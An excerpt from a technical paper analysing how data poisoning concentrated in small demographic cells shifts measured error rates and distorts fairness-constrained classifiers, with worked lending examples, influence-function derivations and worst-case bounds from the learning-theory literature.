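In a 5% cell, the poisoned and clean masses are equal when poisoned records make up 4.8% of the data. In a 30% cell, the figure is 23%. The algebra is simpler with the ratio r of poisoned to clean records, which Chang and colleagues use. Then s = r/(p + r), and the two masses are equal when r = p.

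At this level s is one half, and the rate has moved half as far as it ever can. The level is also a breakdown point in the strict sense. If the classifier approves a share 1 − F of the poison, the measured rate is

½F + ½(1 − F) = ½

whatever F is. The attacker can make the measured rate the same for a cell in which the classifier approves everyone and a cell in which it approves no one.

An interval used in survey statistics shows why this cannot happen with less poison. If at most a share s of a cell's records are contaminated and the measured rate is M, the true rate must lie between

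(M − s)/(1 − s) and M/(1 − s)

or between 0 and 1 where these limits fall outside that range. Manski and Molinari (2008), in *Skip sequencing*, used this interval for errors in yes-or-no survey answers, and they credit it to work by Joel Horowitz and Manski in 1995. In a survey of older Americans, 7.3% reported needing help with bathing. Manski and Molinari calculated that if up to a quarter of the answers were contaminated, the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 9.7%.

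For the 5% cell at ε = 0.01, a measured rate of 0.499 means the true rate is between about 0.40 and 0.60. If M is the measured rate and s is the contaminated share of the cell, the interval spans 0 to 1 only when 1 − s ≤ M ≤ s, which requires s to be at least one half.

A measurement can still be informative past the breakdown point. Horowitz and Manski asked which true values are compatible with the data, rather than how far an estimate can move. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, points out that this approach can give informative limits on a mean at any contamination below 100%, even though the mean is not a robust estimator. For example, if up to 90% of a cell's records might be poisoned and the measured approval rate is 5%, the true rate cannot exceed 50%.

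### Why trimming outliers cannot help

Robust statistics usually protects an average by limiting extreme values. Trimming removes a share of the largest and smallest observations, and clipping moves values beyond a fixed limit to that limit. Both work for ordinary measurements because the most damaging values lie far from the rest. But every value in an approval rate is 0 or 1, and a poisoned record that the classifier refuses contributes the same 0 as a refused genuine member of the cell.

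Trimming can increase the shift. If the bank drops the lowest 10% and the highest 10% of the values in the 5% cell before averaging, it removes equal numbers of zeros and ones and turns a rate of F into (F − 0.1)/0.8. The clean rate becomes 0.625 instead of 0.6, and the shift at ε = 0.01 grows from 0.101 to 0.126. Clipping the values to 0.1 and 0.9 shrinks both the shift and every real difference between groups by a fifth. The median would be 1 for any cell in which the classifier approves more than half of the records.

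More sophisticated estimators that use only the decisions cannot do much better. In a large sample, the decisions in a cell reduce to one number, the measured rate. Two true rates that differ by s/(1 − s) can produce the same measured rate, one when the poison is approved and the other when it is refused, so any method must be wrong by at least half that difference in one of the two cases. In the 5% cell at ε = 0.01, this minimum is 0.101. The ordinary measured rate has a worst-case error of 0.168 over all possible values of F, and a bank that knew the level of contamination could reach the minimum by taking the midpoint of the interval of possible true rates. No such correction can reduce the worst-case error by more than half.

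Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, proved more generally that for data in any number of categories, the sample average has the best possible rate of error, up to a constant factor. This holds even against an attacker who sees the data before changing them, and knowing ε does not improve the rate. By contrast, the average is about the worst choice for estimating the mean of a normal distribution from contaminated data. A filter that protects a group's error rate has to use information other than the decisions, such as the borrowers' features or where the records came from.

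### Predictions for measured rates

Three predictions follow from the formulas above. No one has reported them as results, and they will hold for a trained classifier only to the extent that training follows the measured rates.

1. The size of the cell determines how far poison can move an error rate, and the size of the group matters only through it. In Adult, women are a third of the data, but *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) counts only 1,769 high earners among the 16,192 women. High-earning women are therefore 3.6% of the 48,842 records. If ε is 0.05, poison can make up at most 14% of all women's records but 59% of high-earning women's records. An attacker should find it much easier to distort equal opportunity than demographic parity on these data.

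The differences between cells should also be smaller in COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending. *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017) counts 5,278 defendants, with cells ranging from 822 white defendants who reoffended (16%) to 1,661 Black defendants who reoffended (31%). The smallest cell should be only about twice as sensitive as the largest, compared with about thirteen times in Adult. Chang and colleagues, who poisoned both data sets, report the same totals for COMPAS, but their percentages by race do not match them, so the 2017 paper's counts are a safer source for the cell sizes.

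2. Adversarial sampling should move a rate nearly as far as adversarial labelling, provided the cell contains enough people whom the classifier gets wrong. A genuine minority borrower who repaid but whom the classifier refuses lowers the measured true positive rate exactly as much as a refused defaulter whom someone has relabelled as having repaid. False labels add to the supply of such records without making each one stronger.

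Suppose the loan broker holds files with the same mix as the bank's 1,000. They include 16 minority borrowers who repaid but whom the classifier would refuse, and adding them lowers the measured rate from 60% to 43%. Someone who could also relabel the 48 refused minority defaulters in those files as having repaid could lower it to 23%. False labels should lower the rate more than sampling does, especially where the classifier is already accurate, because sampling cannot lower the rate if the classifier approves everyone in the cell who repaid.

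3. The effect should flatten as ε grows, and it should flatten first in the smallest cells. For the 5% cell, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the fall in the measured rate by only a fifth, from 0.414 to 0.500. For the 30% cell it increases the fall by two thirds. The bend comes around ε = p/(1 + p), so in Adult the rate for high-earning women should already be flattening when 3.5% of the data are poison. An experiment that starts at 10% would miss the steep part of the curve and would understate the advantage of attacking a small cell.

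## How the fairness constraint turns that shift into classification errors

When poison lowers a small cell's measured true positive rate, a bank that enforces equal opportunity has to change its decisions until the measured rates match again. It can approve more people in the small group, refuse more people in the large one, or do both. If everything involved is smooth, the influence function of constrained training shows how the bank divides that adjustment between the two groups.

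### Differentiating the optimality conditions

A true positive rate counts yes-or-no decisions, so on a finite data set it moves in steps and has no useful derivative. The usual remedy is to replace each decision with a smooth value g(x) between 0 and 1, such as the predicted probability of repayment. For equal opportunity, the smoothed gap is

c(θ) = E[g(X) | minority, Y = 1] − E[g(X) | majority, Y = 1]

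The bank minimises its average loss L(θ) subject to c(θ) = 0. At an unconstrained optimum the gradient of L is zero. At a constrained optimum θ*, it only has to be proportional to the gradient of the gap, which gives two conditions:

∇L(θ*) + λA = 0 and c(θ*) = 0

Here A is the gradient of c, and λ is the same Lagrange multiplier that the algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues searches for. If the bank allowed a small gap k instead of zero, its lowest achievable loss would change by −λk.

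Now move a small share ε of the data to a record z. Both conditions change with the data, and differentiating them at ε = 0 gives

Hθ′ + Aλ′ + b = 0

Aᵀθ′ + IF_c(z) = 0

where θ′ and λ′ are the rates at which the parameters and the price change. According to the second equation, the parameters must move far enough to cancel the shift that the poison causes in the measured gap.

| Symbol | Meaning | Explicit factor 1/p? |
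|---|---|---|
| H | Hessian of the Lagrangian: second derivatives of L plus λ times those of c | No |
| A | Gradient of the gap c with respect to the parameters (Aᵀ is its transpose) | No |
| ∇ℓ(z) | Gradient of the loss on the record z | No |
| IF_c(z) | Influence of z on the measured gap, with the classifier held fixed | Yes |
| ∇IF_c(z) | Gradient of that influence with respect to the parameters | Yes |
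| b | ∇ℓ(z) + λ∇IF_c(z) | In its second part only |

Differentiation also adds a multiple of A to b, because the clean data lose some weight. That part changes λ′ but has no effect on θ′. Solving the first equation for θ′, substituting into the second to find λ′, and then putting λ′ back gives the constrained influence function:

θ′ = −Mb − H⁻¹A(AᵀH⁻¹A)⁻¹ IF_c(z)

with M = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹A(AᵀH⁻¹A)⁻¹AᵀH⁻¹

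M is the inverse Hessian with one direction removed. Because AᵀM = 0, the term −Mb moves the parameters without changing the gap. The remaining term closes the gap that the poison opened, with the smallest increase in loss. Without a constraint, M is H⁻¹ and the formula reduces to the ordinary influence function, −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z). Equalized odds has two gaps, so A has two columns and IF_c(z) has two entries, but the formula stays the same.

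The algebra is standard in optimisation. *Deep Declarative Networks* (2019) gives a formula of the same form for any smooth problem whose equality constraint depends on its input. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) differentiates the same kind of conditions so that a neural network can train through a final step that makes its predictions fair. That derivative measures the effect of changes in the network's raw outputs, whereas a poisoning analysis measures the effect of changes in the data.

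### Which terms grow as the cell shrinks

For a record in the minority's cell of borrowers who repaid, the influence on the gap is (g(x) − F)/p, where F is the cell's average value of g and p is the cell's share of the data. This is the formula for a fixed classifier with g in place of the yes-or-no decision. If F is 0.8 and the classifier gives the record a value near 0, the influence is about −16 in a 5% cell. A similar record in a 45% majority cell has an influence of about +1.8. Records of borrowers who defaulted have no influence on this gap and can move the model only through ∇ℓ(z).

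The gradient of the influence also contains 1/p, but different records make the gradient large. A borrower whom the classifier refuses with near certainty shifts the measured gap a lot, but a small change in the parameters barely alters that borrower's g(x). A borrower close to the decision boundary may shift the gap much less, but their g(x) responds strongly to the parameters. Such a record matters through b, and only when λ is not zero, that is, when the constraint already leaves the bank worse off on clean data.

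How far the model moves therefore depends not only on cell size but also on how strongly the gap responds to the parameters. If A is small, the parameters must change a lot to close even a modest gap. The relative curvature of the loss also matters, because the bank adjusts the parameters mostly in directions where the loss is flat. Doubling the curvature in every direction would double the loss added by closing the gap but would not change the step.

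The Hessian can also contain a hidden factor of 1/p, as it did in the earlier logistic regression, which had a separate parameter for each group and no fairness constraint. A test that isolates the constraint's effect therefore has to compare the constrained model with an unconstrained one that has the same group-specific parameters.

The first-order change in clean loss is simpler than the change in the parameters. Since ∇L = −λA and Aᵀθ′ = −IF_c(z), the clean loss changes at the rate

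∇Lᵀθ′ = λ IF_c(z)

The change in clean loss can be negative. If the clean classifier loses accuracy because it has to raise the minority's true positive rate, then poisoned points that it approves raise the measured rate without any change to the classifier. The bank can then adjust the classifier less, which improves its accuracy on clean data but widens the true gap between the groups. If λ is zero, the clean loss does not change to first order, and the damage initially grows in proportion to ε².

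### How published influence functions treat the constraint

Statisticians have studied restricted estimators for decades, but usually with restrictions that do not depend on the data. *Influence Function Analysis of the Restricted Minimum Divergence Estimators* (Ghosh, 2014) considers estimators that choose the model distribution closest to the data while the parameters satisfy a known equation h(θ) = 0. For example, a researcher might fix one parameter at a hypothesised value and estimate the others. Contamination cannot make the estimate violate such a restriction, so the influence function has no component pointing off it. In the notation above, IF_c(z) = 0 and only −Mb remains.

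Ghosh concluded that if the unrestricted estimator has a bounded influence function, so does the restricted one. The restricted estimator can also have a bounded influence function when the unrestricted one does not, because the restriction may remove the only direction in which contamination had unlimited effect. A known restriction can therefore make an estimator more robust, but a fairness constraint estimated from poisoned data gives the poison another way to affect the classifier, and this effect grows as the cell shrinks.

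Felipe, Jaenada and colleagues (2023), in *Restricted distance-type Gaussian estimators based on density power divergence*, also used a fixed restriction. The matrix M appears in their theorem on the estimator's large-sample distribution. Their formula for the influence function combines the unrestricted solution with the restriction and generally satisfies neither. For example, if the curvature matrix is the identity and the restriction fixes the first of two parameters, a pull of (1, 1) should have an influence of (0, 1). Their formula gives (½, 1), which moves the fixed parameter, while M gives the correct influence.

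*Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (Wang, Rockafellar and Ban, 2026) contains the closest published match to the formula above. Its method lets a training record affect the loss, the constraints or both, and it allows inequality constraints. If constraint j is an average over N_j records, removing one of them changes it by an amount proportional to 1/N_j. For a constraint measured on one cell, N_j is pn, where n is the size of the whole data set, so the change includes the same factor 1/p. The method still divides by N_j after removing a record, so removing a refused borrower leaves the approval rate unchanged when it should raise it.

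Wang, Rockafellar and Ban prove that a directional derivative exists under two conditions. The gradients of the active constraints must be linearly independent, so that no constraint repeats another. The Lagrangian must also curve upwards in every direction that leaves the binding constraints unchanged. This is weaker than requiring upward curvature in all directions, so it can hold even for a neural network. They find the derivative by solving a small quadratic programme, which can give different answers for adding and removing the same record. This happens when a constraint is just about to bind, because it restricts movement in only one direction.

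Their experiments suggest that predictions should account for the constraint's own sensitivity. They trained an image classifier on handwritten digits with three groups, requiring that no group's loss exceed the average by more than a set amount. They then removed 100 influential training images one at a time, retraining each time. Their predicted changes in loss on one misclassified test image correlated at 0.90 with the actual changes. When they replaced the constraint with a penalty and used the ordinary influence function, the correlation was about 0.62 even after tuning. This is good evidence for the general method when single records change, but the groups differed in their mix of digits and the test did not vary group size.

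Wang, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*, used a fairness penalty. They estimated a record's influence by reversing one small step of gradient descent, which requires no inverse Hessian, and split the result into a loss part and a fairness part. The fairness part does not grow as the cell shrinks. For equal opportunity, every minority borrower who repaid has a weight of −1 and every majority borrower who repaid has +1, or the signs are reversed.

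The factor disappears because of how they define the gap. They compare the groups' contributions to the average over the whole data set and do not divide by the size of each cell:

E[g(X) · 1{majority, Y = 1}] − E[g(X) · 1{minority, Y = 1}]

Each cell's contribution is its average multiplied by its share. In the invented bank table, the cells have shares of 0.60 and 0.04, so equal true positive rates of 80% would give contributions of 0.48 and 0.032. For the contributions to be equal, the minority's average would have to be fifteen times the majority's. Wang, Wang and Liu resampled the Adult census data to balance labels and groups, which makes every cell the same size. The gap between contributions is then proportional to the gap between the averages, but their results cannot show how influence depends on p.

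The same paper analyses the covariance between group membership and the classifier's output, which does compare averages correctly. If the minority makes up a share π of the data, each minority record has a weight of 1 − π and each majority record has a weight of π. With a 10% minority, a minority record therefore weighs nine times as much as a majority record. (The paper states that these weights are half those for its demographic-parity gap, but this is true only when the groups are equally large.) The relation between influence and group size thus depends on which version of the constraint a programmer uses, even when the versions share a name.

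### Which group gives way in a smooth problem

A hypothetical example shows how the adjustment is divided between groups. The majority makes up 90% of the population and the minority 10%, and half of each group repays. Credit scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. The bank sets a separate approval threshold for each group to make as few errors as possible.

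With clean data, the best threshold is 0 for both groups. Each has a true positive rate of 84.1%, so equal opportunity already holds and λ = 0. The attacker then adds genuine minority borrowers who repaid despite extremely low scores. An unconstrained bank would ignore a small number of them, since it could approve them only by approving nearly everyone in the minority. But they lower the minority's measured true positive rate, with an influence of −0.841/0.05 = −16.8.

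Moving either threshold by the same amount changes its own group's rate equally, but moving the majority's produces errors among nine times as many people. According to the constrained influence function, the minority's threshold therefore moves nine times as far and closes 90% of the gap. The exact solution at ε = 0.1% gives nearly the same split. The poison lowers the minority's measured rate by 1.7 percentage points, and the bank responds by raising the minority's clean rate by 1.5 points and lowering the majority's by 0.2. The extra errors affect only about 6 people in 100,000, but nearly nine-tenths of those people are in the minority, mostly defaulters whom the bank now approves.

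*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) describes the same tendency for a different family of constraints and unpoisoned data. The best fair predictor differs least from the unconstrained one where data are most plentiful, so less represented people receive the larger corrections. A fair learner that minimises total error tends to make its adjustments where there are few people, because errors there add less to the total.

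The split changes as the poison increases. At ε = 1%, the bank has raised the minority's clean true positive rate to 94.7%, and raising it further would require approving many more defaulters. It therefore lowers the majority's rate as well, to 78.8%. The extra errors now affect 0.87% of all people, about half of them in each group. But the minority's error rate still rises much more, by 4.4 percentage points compared with 0.5 for the majority.

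This example also shows that the factor 1/p amplifies the poison's effect on the minority's threshold but not on the majority's. While the linear approximation holds, poison opens a gap of 0.841ε/p. The majority closes a fraction of that gap equal to the minority's share of the population, which is 2p here, so the majority's rate falls by about 1.7ε however small the minority is.

Something similar can happen when the constraint already reduces accuracy on clean data and λ is not zero. The clean loss then changes at the rate λ IF_c(z). If the bank can close the gap on the minority's side with a moderate loss of accuracy per person, halving the minority roughly halves λ and doubles IF_c(z), so their product stays about the same. The full factor of 1/p reaches the majority only if adjusting decisions on the minority's side would lose a lot of accuracy per person.

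### A population where the majority pays

Blum and colleagues built such a case to prove their lower bound for equal opportunity. Their population has four kinds of people, the positives and negatives of each group. People of the same kind have identical features, and the classifier can tell the four kinds apart. In their proof, the minority shrinks along with the attacker's budget. For the results below, which are not in their paper, I instead kept the minority at 10% of the population, made half of each group positive, and calculated the best classifier at every ε.

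In the clean data, each majority cell holds 45% of the records and each minority cell holds 5%. A perfect classifier exists, and because half of each group is positive, it satisfies demographic parity as well as equal opportunity and equalized odds. The attacker adds records with the features of minority negatives but the label "positive". No genuine minority positive has those features, so the attacker needs false labels and could not obtain these records through adversarial sampling.

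Let s be the poisoned share of the minority's positive cell, as before, and let r = ε/(1 − ε) be the ratio of poisoned to clean records. The bank chooses u, the share of apparent minority negatives it approves. It may randomise, so u can be any number from 0 to 1.

Without a constraint, the bank keeps u = 0 as long as genuine minority negatives outnumber the poison. It makes no errors on clean people until r = 0.05, or ε = 4.8%. Beyond that point it approves every minority negative, so half of the minority gets a wrong decision.

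Under equal opportunity, the measured minority true positive rate is 1 − s(1 − u). The bank has to match it by refusing a share s(1 − u) of the majority's positives. Its training errors, relative to the clean data, are

0.45s(1 − u) + 0.05u + r(1 − u)

The first part counts refused majority positives, the second counts approved minority negatives, and the third counts the poison the bank refuses. The total is linear in u, so the best u is almost always 0 or 1. With u = 0 the total is 0.45s + r, and with u = 1 it is 0.05.

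At ε = 0.5%, u = 0 is still better. The poison makes up 9.1% of the minority's positive cell, so the bank refuses 9.1% of the majority's positives, or 4.1% of all people. The minority suffers no errors. At ε = 0.55%, u = 0 and u = 1 give equal total error, and with any more poison the bank switches to u = 1. It stops refusing majority positives and approves everyone in the minority. Errors on clean people rise from 4.5% to 5% of the population, but they move entirely from the majority to the minority. Half of the people in the minority get a wrong decision.

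The bank switches from refusing majority positives to approving the whole minority earlier than it would if it could see which records were poisoned. If it counted only errors on clean records, refusing majority positives would be the better choice until ε reached 0.62%. But the bank also counts each refused poisoned record as an error, and approving the whole minority removes those apparent errors.

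Under equalized odds, the bank can't approve every minority negative without also approving every majority negative, which would misclassify another 45% of the population. It therefore keeps u = 0 up to a much larger ε and continues to refuse majority positives. At ε = 1%, it refuses 16.8% of majority positives, or 7.6% of all people. By ε = 13.7%, it refuses 76% of majority positives. It then switches to approving everyone, which gives half of each group a wrong decision.

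| ε | No constraint | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Linear prediction, 9ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.9%, all majority | 0.9%, all majority | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 4.1%, all majority | 4.1%, all majority | 4.5% |
| 1% | 0 | 5%, all minority | 7.6%, all majority | 9% |
| 5% | 5%, all minority | 5%, all minority | 23%, all majority | 45% |
| 10% | 5%, all minority | 5%, all minority | 31%, all majority | 90% |
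| 15% | 5%, all minority | 5%, all minority | 50%: 45% majority, 5% minority | 135% |

(Errors are shares of all clean people.)

In every column, the cell with the leverage is the minority's positive cell, and all the poison goes there. The classifier still makes the right decision for genuine minority positives at every level of contamination. The constraint and the amount of poison determine who gets wrong decisions instead. A bank that monitored only the accuracy of the cell under attack would miss these errors.

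The linear prediction multiplies the influence on the measured rate, 1/0.05 = 20, by the 45% of people in the majority's positive cell. Under equalized odds, it is reasonably accurate up to about ε = 1%, then overstates the damage because the measured rate saturates. Under equal opportunity, it is accurate to within about a tenth until the switch, but it cannot predict the switch or the change in who loses, because a derivative describes only the current solution and the switch replaces that solution with a different one.

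The general formula does not strictly apply at the clean starting point, because the gradients of the active constraints are not linearly independent and the loss has no curvature. All four approval probabilities are at 0 or 1, so the fairness constraint is a fifth active constraint on four quantities. The factor of 9 comes from the exact solution instead, since the fairness constraint alone determines how many majority positives the bank must refuse.

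Here the bank cannot correct the shift by approving more genuine minority positives, because it already approves all of them. It can raise the minority's measured rate only by approving the poison, which is indistinguishable from minority negatives. At ε = 0.1%, the poison is 2% of the positive cell, and approving it means also approving an entire cell of negatives fifty times as large as the poison. In the credit-score example, the bank could still approve more genuine minority positives by lowering the threshold a little.

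### Tolerance, randomness and a mixed attack

In practice, fairness constraints usually allow some gap between groups. If the bank accepts a gap of 5 percentage points under equal opportunity, the poison does no harm until it uses up that tolerance at ε = 0.26%. After that, only the part of the shift beyond 5 points causes errors in the majority. The switch still comes at 0.55%, but it is about half as large. At that point, the bank approves 49% of minority negatives instead of all of them, and that share rises gradually with more poison.

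Randomness matters even more, because the bank can refuse 2% of majority positives only by choosing among identical people at random. If it had to treat identical people alike and match the measured rates exactly, any amount of poison would force it to approve the whole minority under equal opportunity, or to give everyone the same decision under equalized odds. The gradual part of the damage would disappear, which is how a deterministic learner can have a large loss from very little poison in the worst case.

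An attacker who faces equalized odds can do slightly better by splitting the poison equally between points that look like minority negatives but are labeled positive and points that look like minority positives but are labeled negative. At ε = 1%, the measured true positive rate then falls by 9.2 points and the measured false positive rate rises by 9.2 points. The majority's errors come to 8.3% of all people, compared with 7.6% for the original attack, because neither cell is as close to saturation. At ε = 9.1%, the mixed attack gives every minority member a counterpart with the opposite label, and half of the majority then gets a wrong decision. Blum and colleagues use this attack for equalized odds.

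### How the switching points depend on the size of the cell

The same calculation works for any cell size. If each minority cell has share p and each majority cell has share ½ − p, the bank switches at the following ratios of poisoned to clean records.

| Constraint | Ratio r at the switch | ε when p = 5% | ε when p = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Equal opportunity | about p²/(½ − p) | 0.55% | 0.13% |
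| Equalized odds | √(p/2) | 13.7% | 10.1% |

Halving the minority raises the initial rate of damage to the majority from 9ε to 19ε, close to the doubling that the 1/p hypothesis predicts. It also reduces the amount of poison needed to reach the switching point, to half the original amount without a constraint, about a quarter under equal opportunity, and almost three-quarters under equalized odds.

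The p² in the second row also explains the square root in the theorem of Blum and colleagues. They set the minority's share of the population at √ε, which puts the switching point within the attacker's budget. When ε is small, the bank then misclassifies at least about √ε/2 of all people, whether it refuses majority positives or approves minority negatives. For a minority of fixed size, the damage to the majority at first grows in proportion to ε, so the square root describes the worst population for each budget, not how the damage grows in one population as the poison increases.

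## Attackers who see the data and the worst-case theorems

In Huber's model, the attacker chooses the distribution Q before any data exist, and which records come from it is random. A bank's real attackers may have more freedom. An employee who records loan outcomes can read the files before picking which to alter, and a broker can assemble a batch of files, choosing each based on the others. Learning theorists have defined several models of such attackers and proved how much damage the attackers can do in the worst case.

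### What the attacker controls

In malicious noise, each record is independently marked with probability ε, and the attacker can replace the marked records with anything. In the original version, the attacker sees only earlier records. Konstantinov and Lampert use a stronger version in which the attacker sees the whole data set first. In nasty noise, the attacker also chooses which records to replace. With added poison, the attacker adds new records and leaves the clean ones unchanged. One poisoned record for every ten clean ones makes ε about 9.1%. In malicious classification noise, the attacker can change only the labels of randomly marked records.

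The table shows how far about ten bad records could lower the measured approval rate for minority borrowers who repaid. The bank has 1,000 records, including 40 such borrowers, and its classifier approves 24 of them, or 60%.

| Model | What the attacker controls | Lowest measured rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Huber's model | The distribution of the bad records, chosen in advance | 48% |
| Malicious noise | The content of randomly marked records | 48% |
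| Added poison | The content of ten new records | 48% |
| Nasty noise | Which ten records to replace, and their new content | 35% |
| Malicious classification noise | The labels of randomly marked records | 59% |

Nasty noise does about twice the damage because each replacement turns an approved member of the cell into a refused one. The cell's approval rate falls by exactly ε/p, where p is the cell's share of the data, and reaches zero after 24 replacements. The breakdown point drops from p/(1 + p) to p/2, which for this cell means from 3.8% to 2% of the whole dataset. But the slope still contains 1/p, so the hypothesis does not depend on which of the first four models applies.

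The worst-case result depends on the attacker's ability to concentrate poison in one cell. With malicious classification noise, only about one in ten marked records belongs to the minority, and the attacker cannot move the others there. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) shows that when a learner without fairness constraints chooses from a finite set of classifiers, the number of examples that suffices against random label errors also suffices against this attacker.

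The factor of two between malicious and nasty noise also appears in general learning theory. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that the best error a deterministic classifier can guarantee is ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise. At ε = 10%, these are 11% and 20%. Both are of order ε, but these results assume unlimited computing time. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, if the learner has to be fast and only needs to work for one known distribution of features, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates it can tolerate can be arbitrarily large.

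The same paper identifies a class of learners for which the gap is only about a factor of two. Adding a contradictory pair, meaning two records with the same features and opposite labels, does not change their output. Fairness-constrained learners are generally not in this class. The pair adds one error to every classifier, so it does not change which one has the fewest errors, but it also adds a record to each of two cells and can shift the rates measured in both.

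Blum and colleagues do not clearly separate malicious noise from nasty noise. They describe malicious noise as letting the attacker choose any distribution within total variation distance ε of the clean one, which means the attacker can move at most a share ε of the probability. That would let the attacker remove selected clean records, as in nasty noise. But their proofs use only mixtures of clean and added data, so their bounds on measured rates apply to malicious noise.

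### What seeing the data adds in a small cell

Suppose the 40 minority borrowers who repaid are a random sample from a population in which the classifier approves 60%. The attacker will add ten records to the cell and wants to move the measured rate as far from 60% as possible, in either direction. An attacker who can't see the sample does best by adding ten borrowers whom the classifier refuses. The measured rate is then wrong by 12 percentage points on average.

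An attacker who sees the sample can exploit its chance error. If the classifier happens to approve 28 of the 40, adding 10 refused borrowers gives 28 in 50, or 56%, which is 4 points off. Adding 10 approved borrowers gives 38 in 50, or 76%, which is 16 points off. The attacker's best rule is to add approved borrowers whenever the classifier approves more than 25 of the 40, and refused borrowers otherwise. The average error is then about 15 points instead of 12.

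The advantage disappears in a large sample. With 4,000 people in the cell and 1,000 poisoned records, the classifier approves about 2,400 of the clean members, give or take 31. The attacker would switch direction only if the count exceeded 2,500, which almost never happens. Both attackers therefore cause an average error of 12 points, as the maximum-bias curve predicts.

Small cells are also sensitive to random variation in the number of poisoned records. In Huber's model with 1,000 records and ε = 1%, that number has a more than 90% chance of being between 5 and 15. If all the poisoned records enter the cell of 40 and the classifier refuses them, the measured rate falls by about 7 to 16 points. *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) compares random and fixed numbers of poisoned records for prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain a future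 value with a chosen probability. Fixing the number removed this source of variation from the paper's error bound but left the contamination terms unchanged. Those terms remain however many records there are, while the sampling terms shrink to zero as the number of records grows.

Seeing the data can matter even in a large sample if the learner's output depends on fine details of the data. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an algorithm that counts the heads in a set of coin tosses and outputs 1 only if the count is a multiple of 100. An attacker who can add tosses controls the output completely if they see the count first, but can hardly affect how often the output is 1 if they don't.

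The paper proves that seeing the data gives an attacker only a limited advantage in two broad classes of problem. If an algorithm uses the data only through averages measured to limited precision, an attacker who sees the data can do little more than one who commits to an attack in advance. If attackers can only add records, this holds for any algorithm, provided the learner collects a larger sample and trains on a random part of it. A group's measured error rate is a ratio of two averages, so the first result suggests that Huber's model is adequate for cells with thousands of records. The averages in a cell of 40 records are too imprecise for that result to be useful.

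An attacker who sees the data can also add exact copies of individual records with the opposite label, and no classifier can label both a record and its copy correctly. If the poisoned records are instead drawn separately from Q, a very flexible classifier could fit them and the clean records perfectly, because hardly any two borrowers are identical when the features are detailed.

### Two populations that produce the same data

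Konstantinov and Lampert proved four lower bounds for attackers who use malicious noise. Each bound applies to every learning algorithm and any amount of data. The proofs construct two clean populations that need different classifiers, then show how the attacker can make both populations produce identical training data. Huber's minimax argument for the median also used two populations that contamination makes indistinguishable.

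The first theorem concerns demographic parity. We can illustrate its proof with two populations, each with 10,000 borrowers, 10% of whom belong to the minority. Each population has 8,950 ordinary majority borrowers who repay, 950 ordinary minority borrowers who default, 50 farmers and 50 sailors. In the first, the farmers are minority borrowers who repay and the sailors are majority borrowers who default. In the second, the farmers and sailors swap roles.

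The bank can choose between two classifiers that both approve ordinary majority borrowers and refuse ordinary minority borrowers, but one also approves farmers and the other also approves sailors. The attacker adds 50 farmers and 50 sailors with the groups and labels they would have in the other population. The data already contain 50 of each with their true groups and labels, so both populations now produce the same data and the bank can do no better than guess.

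Suppose the farmers are the ones who repay but the bank approves the sailors. It makes 100 extra errors, which is 1% of all decisions, and the gap between the groups' approval rates is 100 percentage points instead of 94.4. In general, with probability at least one half, the excess error is at least r = ε/(1 − ε) and the excess gap is at least

r/(2P₀P₁) = (r/2)(1/P₀ + 1/P₁)

where P₀ and P₁ are the shares of the smaller and larger groups. This holds until the gap reaches its maximum. The right-hand side splits the excess gap between the groups, and each group's part is half of the poison ratio divided by the group's share. In the example, the minority contributes 5 points and the majority 0.6. This agrees with the influence function.

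The second theorem gives a similar bound for equal opportunity. The excess gap in true positive rates is at least r/(2p), where p is the share of the smaller group's positives, again up to a limit. If ε is 1%, the bound is 12.6 percentage points when p is 4% and 25.3 when p is 2%.

These bounds support the prediction about measured rates, but they do not show that a fairness constraint gives small groups their leverage, because they also apply to unconstrained learners. The populations are also unusual. In the example, the better classifier already has a gap of 94.4 points, and the bank has no other classifiers to choose from. Konstantinov and Lampert had to restrict the choice somehow, because a classifier that approves everyone satisfies both fairness criteria on any data.

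The proof also chooses the population to suit the attacker's budget. If there were 100 farmers and 100 sailors instead of 50 of each, the same amount of poison could not hide their true roles, and a bank with enough data would choose correctly. In a fixed population of this kind, the loss stays at zero until there are as many poisoned examples as rare borrowers, and then it jumps. The formula r/(2P₀P₁) gives the worst outcome across many populations.

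### Matching upper bounds

Konstantinov and Lampert also showed that the lower bounds have the right order. One of their learners minimises the measured error plus a fixed weight times the measured fairness gap. For demographic parity, the error contributes a term of order ε to the learner's excess loss on this combined measure, and the gap contributes a term of order ε/P₀. For equal opportunity, p replaces P₀. These guarantees hold against any attacker who uses malicious noise, including one who has seen all the data.

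A further learner handles cases where one classifier is the best in both accuracy and fairness. It looks for a classifier close to the best measured value on both, for which it must know ε and the size of the smaller group or cell. Its excess error is at most 6ε, and its excess demographic-parity gap is at most

8ε/(P₀/3 + ε)

plus sampling errors that vanish as the data grow. For small ε, this is nearly fifty times the lower bound when the minority is small. It also exceeds 100 percentage points, and so guarantees nothing, unless ε is below about P₀/21. For a 10% minority, that is less than half a percent of the data. The theorems therefore establish how the worst case scales with group size but give little idea of the loss to expect in practice.

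Sampling error in the smaller group is of order √(d/(P₀n)), where n is the number of records and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. The learner needs on the order of dP₀/ε² records for this error to fall below the contamination term ε/P₀. The paper gives the order as (P₀/ε)², which is too low when P₀ is small. A smaller group requires fewer records because the contamination term grows faster than the sampling error as P₀ shrinks.

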